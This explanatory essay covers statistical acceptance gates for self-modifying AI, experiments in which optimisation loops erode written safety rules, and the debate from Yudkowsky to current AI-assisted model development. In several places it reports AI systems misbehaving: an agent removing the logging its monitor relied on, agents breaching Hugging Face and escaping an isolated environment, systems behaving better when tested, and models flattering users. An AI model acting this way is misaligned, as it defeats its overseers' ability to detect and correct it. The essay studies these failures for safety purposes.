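A system that judges its rewrites by their scores on a few dozen tasks will sometimes keep a useless one that scored well by luck. Proofs from true axioms would prevent this, but nobody can write them for a real learning system. A statistical test leaves some chance of error, but people can calculate that chance and decide how much of it to accept.

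### One error budget for the whole run

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical certificate of improvement. Their system handles each proposed rewrite as follows:

1. It develops the rewrite and may try it out on practice tasks.
2. It freezes the rewrite, the present version, the scoring rule and the plan for collecting evidence.
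3. It sets aside part of a fixed error budget for this attempt.
4. It runs both versions on freshly drawn tasks and compares their scores task by task.
5. It adopts the rewrite only if a rewrite that was no better would be very unlikely to do so well. If the rewrite fails, that part of the budget is still gone.

Let α_k be the share of the budget for attempt k. If a rewrite is no better than the present version, the test may accept it with a probability of at most α_k. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so the chance of ever adopting a useless or harmful rewrite is at most

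α_1 + α_2 + α_3 + …

Developers assign each attempt a share of the total risk they will tolerate, and the shares add up to no more than that total. This limit holds even if the attempts aren't independent and the run goes on forever. Yudkowsky's argument about compounding risks therefore doesn't apply to a gate that gets stricter fast enough, at least for the kind of damage that the gate measures.

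Take a budget of 0.05 and give attempt k the share 0.05 × 6/(π²k²). The factor 6/π² makes the shares add up to exactly 0.05. Suppose both versions get a score between 0 and 1 on every task. By Hoeffding's bound, which holds for any scores within fixed limits, the gate can certify an average gain over n tasks if the gain exceeds √(2 ln(1/α_k)/n). For an observed gain of 0.05, it therefore needs

n > 2 ln(1/α_k)/0.05² = 800 ln(1/α_k)

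| Attempt | Allowed chance of error | Tasks needed to certify a gain of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 33 | about 2,800 |
| 10th | 1 in 3,300 | about 6,500 |
| 1,000th | 1 in 33 million | about 13,800 |
| Billionth | 1 in 3.3 × 10^19 | about 36,000 |

The number of tasks needed per attempt rises slowly because it depends on the logarithm of α_k. An observed gain of 0.01 takes 25 times as many tasks as a gain of 0.05, or about 70,000 at the first attempt. These figures assume that the gain has already appeared in the sample, but a rewrite with a true gain of 0.05 will show a smaller one about half the time. About 9,200 tasks are enough to give such a rewrite a 90 percent chance of passing at the first attempt, and about 25,800 at the thousandth. Tests designed for a particular kind of score can need fewer.

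A team that can run only 5,000 tasks per attempt could certify an observed gain of 0.05 only at its first three attempts. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that if there is a fixed limit on how strongly the evidence from one attempt can favor a rewrite, the system will adopt only a finite number of rewrites, however long it runs. Developers can avoid this by collecting more evidence per attempt as the run goes on. They can't avoid it by starting a new budget whenever the old one runs low, because the limit on the total risk would no longer hold.

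The experiments show that the gate can work but is often more cautious than necessary. In one, a numerical integration program could change how finely it divided up a curve, and its score was the share of 36 problems it solved accurately enough. When it kept every change that did better on eight sampled tasks, 76.5 percent of 2,000 runs adopted at least one change that was no improvement. With the error budget, no runs did, and the average final score was 77.7 percent instead of 75.8. This took about nine times as many evaluations. A simpler gate, which allowed a 5 percent chance of error at every attempt, also made no mistakes and needed slightly fewer evaluations than the error budget.

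In simulations with random improvements, the budget cut the share of runs with a mistaken change from 3–4 percent to about 0.2 percent. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were changes with no effect, and it also blocked real improvements. When the largest available gain was 0.10, an average of 0.3 improvements per run were adopted under the budget, compared with 1.3 under the simpler gate.

Only one run had both a real learning system and a valid certificate, and it had two attempts. The gate first accepted a version of an image classifier that raised accuracy on held-out pictures from 65.4 to 77.4 percent. It then rejected a version whose small gain during development disappeared on new samples. The original preprint also included longer runs, but a later revision treats them as exploratory, partly because the recorded evidence does not support some of the acceptances.

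### What the certificate covers

The certificate covers only the average score on the declared tasks. If a rewrite makes a coding agent solve 5 percent more problems but also makes it help with burglaries when asked, the gate will correctly certify the rewrite because the score has gone up. Wu and colleagues accept that the budget cannot fix a badly chosen objective and does not limit rare catastrophic losses.

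The system must also be unable to rewrite the evaluator, the fresh tasks or the record of how much budget it has used. The coding agent that removed the logging its own detector relied on broke this condition, and a larger sample would only have confirmed its perfect score. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a later design that limits self-modification to a small adapter and the code around a frozen base model. Sengupta is concerned that a self-evolving agent produces its own data and evaluator, while most statistical guarantees assume that these come from elsewhere.

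ZayxShawn (2026) proposes a less demanding gate in *PACE*. It uses only tasks that one version solves and the other does not. It starts with a stake of 1 and, on each task, bets half its current stake that the new version is the one that succeeds. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The gate adopts the change if the stake reaches 20. If the new version is no better, the bets are fair at best, so the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 20. Eight straight wins are enough (1.5^8 is about 25.6), as are ten wins and one loss. Testing can stop as soon as the stake reaches 20, so the number of tasks does not have to be fixed in advance.

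In one test, small language models rewrote their own instructions in a setting where no large improvement was available. An agent that kept every change with a higher score adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100 percent of them brought no improvement. With PACE, the agent adopted almost none. But PACE's 5 percent limit on the chance of accepting a useless change applies to each candidate separately. Out of a thousand useless candidates, it could still accept as many as 50 on average, so PACE slows the accumulation of errors but does not limit the total.

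### Growing too flexible to learn

Fresh tasks are hard to obtain. An agent that keeps improving itself on the same data can also go wrong by becoming so flexible that it can fit any data. Statisticians measure the flexibility, or capacity, of a family of models by the largest number of examples it can label in every possible way.

Suppose an agent predicts from a temperature reading whether a pump will fail. It starts with a straight-line rule, which can divide the readings at only one point, and may upgrade to curves with more bends. A polynomial of degree d can switch between "fail" and "safe" up to d times, so this family has a capacity of d + 1. With 20 past readings at different temperatures, a polynomial of degree 19 can match any record of failures, even one generated by coin tosses. If the agent judges itself by how well it fits the record, it may count every extra bend as an improvement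 until it has memorized the record without learning anything about pumps.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove a general version of this in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. A standard guarantee in learning theory is that, with enough data, a learner's error will come close to the lowest that its family of models allows, whatever the data are like. They show that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if there is a limit on the capacity of everything its self-modification rule could lead it to. A finite capacity for each version isn't enough. The pump agent's degree is finite at every step, but if it can rise without limit, no amount of data is enough for all the models the agent might reach.

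One proposed rule accepts a change only if it improves the score on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of data. A cap of degree 3 would let the pump agent improve without memorizing.

The theorem assumes that all the data come independently from one unchanging source, which would rarely be true of an AI at work in the world. It also concerns guarantees that must hold for every possible kind of data. Large neural networks can memorize their training examples and still often do well on new ones, so an agent that loses the guarantee may keep learning well. Limiting capacity also does not favor good goals, since a very simple model can have a bad one.

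In a follow-up position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) apply the idea to human correction. They argue that a test of behavior covers the current agent, but not the learner that its next rewrite will produce. For example, an agent might gradually give less weight to human feedback and more to task rewards. It would keep doing well at its tasks while corrections had less and less effect. They want developers to test for this by giving the agent a batch of corrections and checking whether its behavior changes in general or only on those examples. Such a test would be useful because repair can keep damage from accumulating only if corrections still work. Their evidence is a small synthetic study, and they do not claim to have seen the problem in deployed systems.

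*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure drift itself. The researchers had a language model revise its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 rounds and tracked a "Goal Drift Index", which combines changes in the meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical distribution of the model's output. They stopped a task if the index passed a threshold, and used separate checks for broken rules, such as fabricated facts, and for lost progress. The index measures changes in the model's text rather than its goals, so it could miss a new goal if the model kept writing in the same way, and it would count clearer writing as drift. The results also need checking, since the paper gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5 percent in one place and 91.5 percent in another.

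### Four safeguards against the same harm

*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026), a preprint from October, has much better evidence on how acceptance gates affect features that the score hardly measures. Liu and Long studied agents that rewrite the prompts, notes and rules around a fixed language model. They gave each agent four written safeguards against the same harm.

In AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, the agent's notes contain passwords, and in some tasks the note for the app it needs contains another user's working password. One of the four safeguards labels each note with its owner's name. The other three tell the agent to use a password from the notes only if it matches the requester's own, to check whose account it has logged in to, and never to use anyone else's login details. In OpsSim, a simulated operations service, the agent clears out old files, and the notes could lead it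 to use a command that would also delete something still in use. The most important safeguard in OpsSim is to ask the owner first.

The researchers measured harm with all 16 combinations of safeguards, and called a combination protected if the agent did harm in at most 5 percent of the tasks with a trap. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent's model, either the owner labels or the password check was enough to protect the agent in AppWorld, so deleting one while the other remained changed almost nothing. Deletions that left the agent protected caused new harm in 1.6 percent of trap tasks, compared with 42 percent for deletions that left it unprotected. A typical batch of 40 tasks contained about four traps, so it had only about a 6 percent chance of revealing a deletion that left the agent protected.

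So and colleagues then ran 411 loops under ten gate rules. In 393, they deleted a randomly chosen safeguard in each of up to eight generations and recorded whether the gate kept the change. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the text freely.

### Drift and selection

Whether a gate keeps a deletion depends mainly on how the safeguard affects task success. Let g be the average gain in success from the deletion, n the number of tasks in the batch, and σ the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions on a single task. The size of the gain relative to the noise is

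z = g√n/σ

A greedy gate keeps any change that solves more tasks than the old version. A paired test compares the two versions on the same tasks and keeps the change only if the gain is statistically significant. Their chances of accepting the deletion are approximately

greedy: Φ(z)
paired test: Φ(z − z_α)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and z_α is the significance threshold, 1.645 for a 5 percent test.

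| z | Greedy gate accepts | Paired test accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 84% | 26% |
| 1.645 | 95% | 50% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 91% |

When z is near zero, the safeguard barely lowers the agent's score, and noise determines whether it is kept (drift). When z is large, the safeguard makes the agent less successful, and selection removes it. A paired test helps greatly against drift but not against selection, because the test is supposed to accept deletions that really raise the score.

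The safeguards in AppWorld barely reduced task performance. Greedy gates accepted 48 percent of the deletions, and paired tests accepted 4 percent. Five of the six greedy loops ended unprotected, four of them with no safeguards left. None of the six paired loops ended unprotected. The greedy agents did not perform better as a result, solving 36 percent of new ordinary tasks compared with 40 percent for the original agent.

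Even 0.04 adds up over many generations. If the measured rates hold, the paired test has a projected 19 percent chance of leaving the agent unprotected after 64 generations and a 77 percent chance after 200.

In OpsSim, the researchers controlled how many tasks a safeguard made an agent lose. They had the owner stay silent on some tasks, so an agent that insisted on asking first could not finish them. When the safeguard lost the agent 15 percent of its ordinary tasks, all six agents kept their protection under paired tests on batches of 20 tasks, but all six lost it with batches of 40.

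The larger batch did worse because it was better at detecting a real gain. Suppose the version without the safeguard solves an extra 15 percent of tasks and never fails where the old version succeeds. The paired test will accept it once it wins at least five tasks, because five wins and no losses would happen by luck only 1 time in 32. The chance of five or more wins is 17 percent with 20 tasks and 74 percent with 40. The researchers' simulation had predicted about two losses among the six 20-task loops, so their perfect record was partly luck, but the formula still implies that the larger batch should do worse.

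An error budget would not have reliably protected these agents either. So and colleagues simulated a paired test with a budget spread over all generations. In AppWorld, the budget reduced the risk of losing protection to practically zero, even after 200 generations. In a version of OpsSim where the safeguards were costly, the risk was still 60 percent. By generation 64, the budgeted test also had only a 4 percent chance of accepting a change that raised success by 0.275.

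### Losses that appear later

Developers could also test for harm directly. So and colleagues tried vetoing any change that caused new harm in the batch, and also tried a larger audit that ran the agent on trap tasks 120 times. They then gave the surviving agents' prompts and rules to Qwen3-30B, a weaker model, as a company might when switching to a cheaper one. The table shows the AppWorld results from six loops for each gate. The last gate removes each remaining safeguard in turn and accepts a change only if the agent stays protected every time.

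| Gate | Loops that ended unprotected | Average deletions needed to lose protection | Password misuse with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Greedy, with a veto on new harm | 1 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Greedy, with a 120-run audit | 0 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Greedy, with each safeguard removed in turn | 0 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Paired test | 0 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

After the large audit, every agent was still safe with its own model, but one more deletion would have left most of them unprotected. The safeguards were interchangeable for DeepSeek but not for Qwen3-30B, which relied mainly on the owner labels. Agents that had been safe with DeepSeek did very little harm when they were switched to stronger models instead. The paired test performed best because it changed almost nothing in a setting where keeping the safeguards had no downside.

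In AppWorld, freezing the safety text while a language model could rewrite everything else preserved the safeguards in all four agents. These agents also succeeded more often on average than agents under any other gate that allowed the same free rewriting. But one of them acquired a new tip, outside the frozen text, that discouraged extra account checks. In OpsSim, freezing only the rule about asking the owner kept all six agents protected but lowered their success rate by 5 percentage points.

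Testing by removing each safeguard in turn also kept all six OpsSim agents protected, but the agents lost 35 points because they had to keep several safeguards that lowered their scores. The test also missed changes in wording, and the password check got weaker in all three AppWorld loops that allowed free rewriting.

The researchers also ran GEPA, an existing program that optimizes prompts, three times. It left every safety rule unchanged, but in two of the runs it rewrote the format of the notes into an instruction to log in with the stored password. DeepSeek still followed the safety rules. Qwen3-30B misused passwords in 2 of 40 runs with one rewritten prompt and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the original text.

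These experiments show how a gate can lose safeguards, but not how often that happens in practice, because the researchers made nearly all the deletions themselves. They covered only two simulated settings, each with one kind of harm. In other settings the researchers tried, strong models avoided the harm without any written rule, so losing the rule would have mattered little. Of 177 predictions the researchers registered in advance, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Half of the 14 tests behind the researchers' main claims came out as predicted. They report that none of the misses reverses a claim, and in several the effect was in the expected direction but weaker or stronger than predicted.

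### Testing for goals

The language models in these loops never changed, so the safeguards eroded without any change of goal. But the two formulas apply to anything a rewrite alters, including an AI's goals. In the earlier example, an agent heads for red things in mazes where every door is red. A rewrite that turns a door-seeker into an equally fast red-seeker has a z of zero, so a gate that requires significant evidence will rarely adopt it. If the red-seeker reaches the door a little sooner and scores 0.01 more, the rewrite is a real improvement in those mazes. About 70,000 mazes would be enough to certify it under the error budget, and testing in more mazes of the same kind would make the gate more likely to adopt the wrong goal.

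Developers could test for good conduct directly. Suppose they want to show that an AI misbehaves in fewer than one in a million cases, and they reject any rewrite that misbehaves even once during the test. With the same error budget, they would need about 3.5 million trials at the first attempt and 17 million at the thousandth. That many trials may be practical for short conversations, but not for tasks that take a day. The trials must also be a fair sample of the cases the AI will meet later, and the AI must not behave better because it recognizes a test, as Ofria's digital organisms evolved to do.

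With those conditions in place, a statistical gate can limit the chance of ever adopting a rewrite that behaves worse, however long the run. It can't guarantee that the goal is intact, because an AI with a different goal may behave just as well in every case the developers sample. A proof could in principle cover the unsampled cases, but only if the developers could state the goal precisely enough to prove something about it. Freezing is the only remedy here that doesn't depend on detecting damage, but it requires knowing what to freeze. People can identify and freeze a written rule about passwords, but nobody yet knows which parameters encode the goal in a model that retrains itself.

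## How did the warning shape safety research, and did AI developers follow it?

In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that Friendly AI needs repeated cycles of self-improvement that "precisely preserve a stable optimization target". He feared that AI would mature in a form where nobody could find that target, let alone protect it. He thought two of the field's most successful methods, evolutionary programming and neural networks, could not preserve it. Evolutionary programming relies on chance, so the code it produces usually does what people ask under the conditions they tested, but may also do something else. Neural networks are opaque, and the people who spent decades perfecting them had not been thinking about Friendliness.

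He thought developers could not add Friendliness to a finished design as a module. His nightmare scenario was a catalog of powerful public techniques that people could combine into an unfriendly AI, but could not use to build a Friendly one without redoing thirty years of research. He compared this rework to the Y2K problem, when companies paid heavily to fix old programs that stored years as two digits.

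In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) also compared this kind of AI research to natural selection, since both can accumulate working parts without anyone understanding the whole. He thought the danger was that researchers would build an intelligent program and believe, with no good reason, that it would be friendly. He did not consider their ignorance deadly as long as they were aware of it.

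### Theory before building

The chapter sorts plans for dealing with AI by how many people have to cooperate. A local plan needs one determined group, a majoritarian plan needs most people in the field or most governments, and a unanimous plan fails if anyone refuses. Yudkowsky expected that the first AI to pass some threshold of self-improvement would determine everything that followed, so he favored a local plan in which one group makes sure that this AI is Friendly. He argued that raising a hundred million dollars, though hard, is much easier than changing politics worldwide.

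He thought halting a technology was impossible because it usually requires unanimity. He would not argue for restricting supercomputers either, because the raw materials for AI were already everywhere. He wrote that people lacked only the knowledge to build dangerous AI, whereas nuclear weapons require large, visible installations such as centrifuges.

Yudkowsky and colleagues agreed in 2010 that competition would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. They wanted computer scientists to study programs that modify themselves while keeping stable goals, starting with toy systems such as the Gödel machine and gradually making them less idealized. MIRI's work on tiling agents followed this approach.

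The plan's weakness was that someone had to finish the theory and then build a Friendly AGI before anyone who had skipped the theory built an unfriendly one.

### Critics who wanted to build and test

Legg's 2008 comment was about this weakness, since he expected the first powerful AGI to arrive before a solution to Friendliness. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel argued more broadly against the strategy. He knew the institute well, because it had helped fund his OpenCog project in 2008 and he had held the title of Director of Research there.

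Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, attacked the claim that anyone who develops advanced AGI without a provably safe design will probably end the human race. He had not found a clear argument for this anywhere, so he put one together from four premises:

- A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for them.
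- An AGI that reaches a certain level is fairly likely to improve itself extremely fast, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
- This will probably end badly unless the AGI began with a provably Friendly design.

Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible but doubted the others. He thought human values were fairly robust, since they had already changed a great deal. He also expected fairly gradual progress toward the level where a very fast takeoff becomes possible.

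In his essay, Goertzel also questioned whether provable safety is feasible. He argued that a proof about a physical computer depends on current physics, which may need revision, and that "Friendliness" is too vague to put in a theorem. He suspected that any system with general intelligence and a realistic amount of computing power would be partly unpredictable. He thought his own design, GOLEM, might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computation to run.

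He proposed building early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and helpers for scientists, and studying their ethics by experiment. Researchers would develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide together whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology.

Experiments on weak systems have taught researchers a lot about goals. Nobody was harmed when the CoinRun agent ran past its coin, and the failure led to a simple remedy. This supports Goertzel against the view that theory has to come first, but it does not show that the lessons will hold for an AI much more capable than those studied. Developers have kept building more capable systems without waiting for either the theory or the collective decision.

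In a later review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) complained that people often presented arguments for the possibility of disaster as if they showed that disaster was likely. He also observed that MIRI's theorems had no particular practical implications yet. But the review is good evidence of Yudkowsky's influence. In 2010 Goertzel had listed Bostrom among the thinkers who did not accept the Scary Idea. In 2015 he found nearly all the book's core ideas in Yudkowsky's work, and the book had helped make public figures such as Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking worry about AI.

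The philosopher Colin Allen objected to Yudkowsky's description of engineering in a reply that accompanies Yudkowsky (2012), *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, which repeats parts of the 2008 argument. Yudkowsky warned designers against choosing the wrong target and against trusting a system outside the conditions where they had tested it. Allen thought this was about as helpful as telling a stockbroker to buy low and sell high. He argued that engineers modify inherited designs through cycles of testing and refinement, so the risks depend on which existing systems people develop further. An AGI developed from self-driving cars might pose different dangers from one developed from military robots.

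What AI developers went on to do fits Allen's description much better than Yudkowsky's plan. But people can refine a design only if they survive its failures and can still change it. Yudkowsky answered in 2008 that programmers can rewrite an AI without its consent only while they are smarter than it is. If a fault first appears after that point, they may not get another chance to refine the design.

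### An argument in 2013

In October 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, discussed the strategy with three outsiders: Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics (MIRI, 2014). Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

In Open Philanthropy's edited transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Muehlhauser compared Friendly AI to autopilot software, where engineers choose an architecture that lets them guarantee certain behavior. MIRI was preparing for this kind of design, though Muehlhauser, its director, thought the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which would look very different. Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of rescuing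 a random AGI project at the last minute by showing it some results, and was counting on a project that had taken safety seriously from the beginning.

He did not want to prove everything about an AI, though, and accepted some opaque parts:

| Part of the AI | Yudkowsky's view in 2013 |
|---|---|
| A program that suggests proofs | Acceptable, unless it is a hostile superintelligence that can escape |
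| Learned vision, with a well-understood learning algorithm | Basically acceptable |
| Learned policies for acting in the world | A little worrying, but basically acceptable at the level of power in 2013 |
| Mutated policies, chosen because they did best in simulations | More worrying |
| Such policies when they control self-modification | Perhaps usable after another fifty years of research |

The last row combines evolutionary search with self-modification. He thought very few AI programs of the time resembled it, and named Eurisko as a possible exception.

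Yudkowsky worried more about errors in an AI's values than in its beliefs because "reality bites back" only against beliefs. If an AI starts to believe that things fall upward, its predictions will fail, and the healthy parts of the system can detect the error. If an error changes a tenth of its utility function, no observation will contradict the new values, and the other nine-tenths may not detect a problem. In the earlier model of damage and repair, the repair rate is high for mistaken beliefs but almost zero for mistaken values, unless people or safeguards correct them.

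Steinhardt asked Yudkowsky whether he distrusted all statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky said he trusted them to cover exactly what they claimed, such as the next draw from a barrel after a thousand draws from it. But a guarantee based on running a policy 10,000 times in simulation does not cover running it once in the real world, where conditions differ, and becoming superintelligent would change many conditions at once.

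Steinhardt replied that the world constantly changes, so an AI that could not cope with change would fail before it became superintelligent. Amodei similarly suggested that many potentially dangerous AIs would first make mistakes that stopped them from working. Yudkowsky answered that working is necessary for an AI to be safe, but not sufficient. The CoinRun experiment supports this point, since the agent crossed unfamiliar levels skillfully while pursuing the wrong goal. It is weaker evidence about how often this would happen in an AI that understands the world well.

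Steinhardt also questioned whether safety had to be built in from the start. He thought that the more safety research people did, the later in development they could add safety. Building it in from the start would require less research, but it would mean persuading many more developers.

### What developers built instead

Developers did turn to machine learning, although large neural networks trained by gradient descent are less of a kluge than Muehlhauser expected. They mostly used evolutionary search for narrower jobs, such as finding algorithms. Amodei had already said in 2013 that Google would probably not build a vision system out of evolving programs because it would be bad design, regardless of the safety issues. Developers have largely avoided using evolution to build general AI, as Yudkowsky advised, but probably because another method worked better. They did not follow his advice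 to wait until they understood what they were building.

AI developers also added safety late, as Steinhardt had thought possible. At the meeting he described programs that learn a goal by watching a person drive. Researchers assume that the driver cares to some unknown degree whether a road is smooth, bumpy or slippery, and the program infers how much from the driver's choices. He expected companies to want better ways of specifying goals. Yudkowsky asked who was working on the general problem, and said he expected that nobody would be for another thirty years.

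Four years later, Paul Christiano, Amodei, Legg and several colleagues trained agents by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which they preferred. Developers then used versions of this method to make language models more helpful and less harmful. Yudkowsky had been too pessimistic about whether anyone would try. But he had warned at the meeting that an AI that learns what people agree with will learn all the ways to fool them. This was a good prediction, because language models trained on human approval often tell users what they want to hear.

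### From a theory to a halt

MIRI continued its theoretical work for several years, but announced in 2020 that its main research effort since 2017 had largely failed. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans.

Readers asked how confident MIRI was that a research organization could influence policy, and whether it might do better to speed up human cognitive enhancement. Yudkowsky had considered enhancement at the start of his career but chose AI, largely because he expected enhancement to arrive too late. A long halt would weaken that reason by giving people time to develop other routes to greater intelligence.

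Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued for a halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say that developers grow modern AIs rather than design them, and that training does not reliably produce the goals developers want. They conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They call for an international ban, with governments monitoring the advanced chips that AI requires.

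In 2008, Yudkowsky mostly worried about whether an AI would keep a good goal through a long series of self-rewrites. The book's argument applies even if an AI never rewrites itself, because ordinary training may give it the wrong goal from the start. The argument relies much more on the gap between a score and a goal than on small errors accumulating.

The plan for avoiding disaster changed even more. Yudkowsky had once dismissed a halt as impossible because it would need everyone to cooperate, but it became his main recommendation. One good reason for the change is that his earlier picture of AI development was wrong. The most capable models need huge data centers of specialized chips, which are much easier to inspect than ordinary computers. That makes a halt more practical than he thought in 2008, though competition between countries and companies is still the obstacle that he and his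 colleagues described in 2010.

The book's confident title is harder to justify. The experiments on learned goals show that training can produce the wrong goal, but also that people can sometimes predict or prevent this. Goertzel's complaint about treating a possibility as a likelihood still has some merit.

### AI that helps to build its successor

AI now does much of the work of building AI. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark (2026) use "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. They say that Anthropic is "not there yet" and that reaching that point isn't inevitable. But according to Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, and Claude, the company's AI model, writes around 80 percent of the company's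 code.

Favaro and Clark also report that in March 2024 Claude could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later it could complete tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and a year after that, twelve hours. In engineering, people still supply the goal but no longer have to supply the method. In research, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running well-specified experiments.

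Eight times as much code does not mean that AI improves eight times as fast. Suppose that writing code used to take half the time needed to develop a model, and that AI makes this half eight times faster while everything else takes as long as before. Development as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1/(0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8

More code may not mean that engineers get proportionally more done, since some of it may be longer than necessary. The task lengths come from a benchmark run by METR, an outside research organization, but the code figures come from the company itself. The Austrian newspaper Heute's report *KI entwickelt sich bald selbst, warnt Anthropic* points out that Anthropic is about to sell shares to the public and benefits if people think its technology is powerful.

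Heute also reports, citing the news site heise online, that Anthropic admits in its share prospectus to noticing some large leaps in ability only afterward. This is more worrying for safety than the quantity of code, because people can't check a change before adopting it if they don't know it has happened. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, told Cybernews that engineers who can't review the work of AI agents in time may become "rubber stamps". He suggests judging human oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and realize how serious it is.

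Other developers are moving in the same direction. Perrigo (2026) writes in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are working to build self-improving AI while warning about its dangers. *2027*, a personal blog by therandomarchivist, quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (recursive self-improvement). The blog also says that in November OpenAI rated a model called Astra 6.2 "High" for self-improvement. A blog post is weak evidence for such an important claim, which needs confirmation from OpenAI's own documents.

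OpenAI defined these ratings in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. A model is rated "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would. The next level, "Critical", covers fully automated AI research, and OpenAI committed to halting further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

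OpenAI has also stopped work in response to accidents. Cybernews reports that after OpenAI's agents breached part of the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, the company quarantined the model and delayed the relevant training runs. In September 2026 an agent reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate, and the company paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened its safeguards. These pauses show that people can still interrupt the process, but in both cases the agents had already done something OpenAI had not authorized.

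### Is this what Yudkowsky warned about?

There is a good case that using AI models to help build their successors counts as probabilistic self-modification. No developer can prove that a model's goals will stay the same from one version to the next. Training adjusts billions of parameters that nobody fully understands, and people decide whether to release each version largely by testing its behavior. If the old model writes training code, produces training examples or grades the new model's answers, it helps determine the new model's goals. By Yudkowsky's standard, every new version carries some chance of altering the goal.

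Developers keep a target outside the AI, since they can write down how they want their models to behave and train each new model toward that description. Yudkowsky's seed AI, by contrast, would have only whatever the previous version passed on, so any damage to its goal would remain. Developers who return to the same description each time may avoid passing such damage on to the next model.

Suppose each new model has a 1 percent chance of ending up with a damaged goal. The twentieth model has an 18 percent chance of having a damaged goal if later models inherit the damage, but only a 1 percent chance if developers really do start afresh every time.

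Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed in 2025 that a language model can pick up another model's traits from data with no apparent connection to them. They had a model that liked owls generate sequences of numbers, removed anything suspicious, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model came to prefer owls too. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting points. Checking AI-written training data for harmful content may therefore not be enough to stop traits from spreading, but developers may be able to stop some of them by using data from a model with a different starting point.

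A written target also does not guarantee that the AI shares it, because a model with a different goal may still pass every test. Human approval of a change provides little protection if the approver relies on an AI's summary of tests that another AI designed.

People still choose most of the aims, start and stop the training runs, and can go back to an earlier model. The process is more like a company developing a series of products with AI's help than a single system rewriting itself. It would come much closer to Yudkowsky's description if models began to decide what to train their successors to do and whether the results were good enough, especially if they produced new versions faster than people could examine them.
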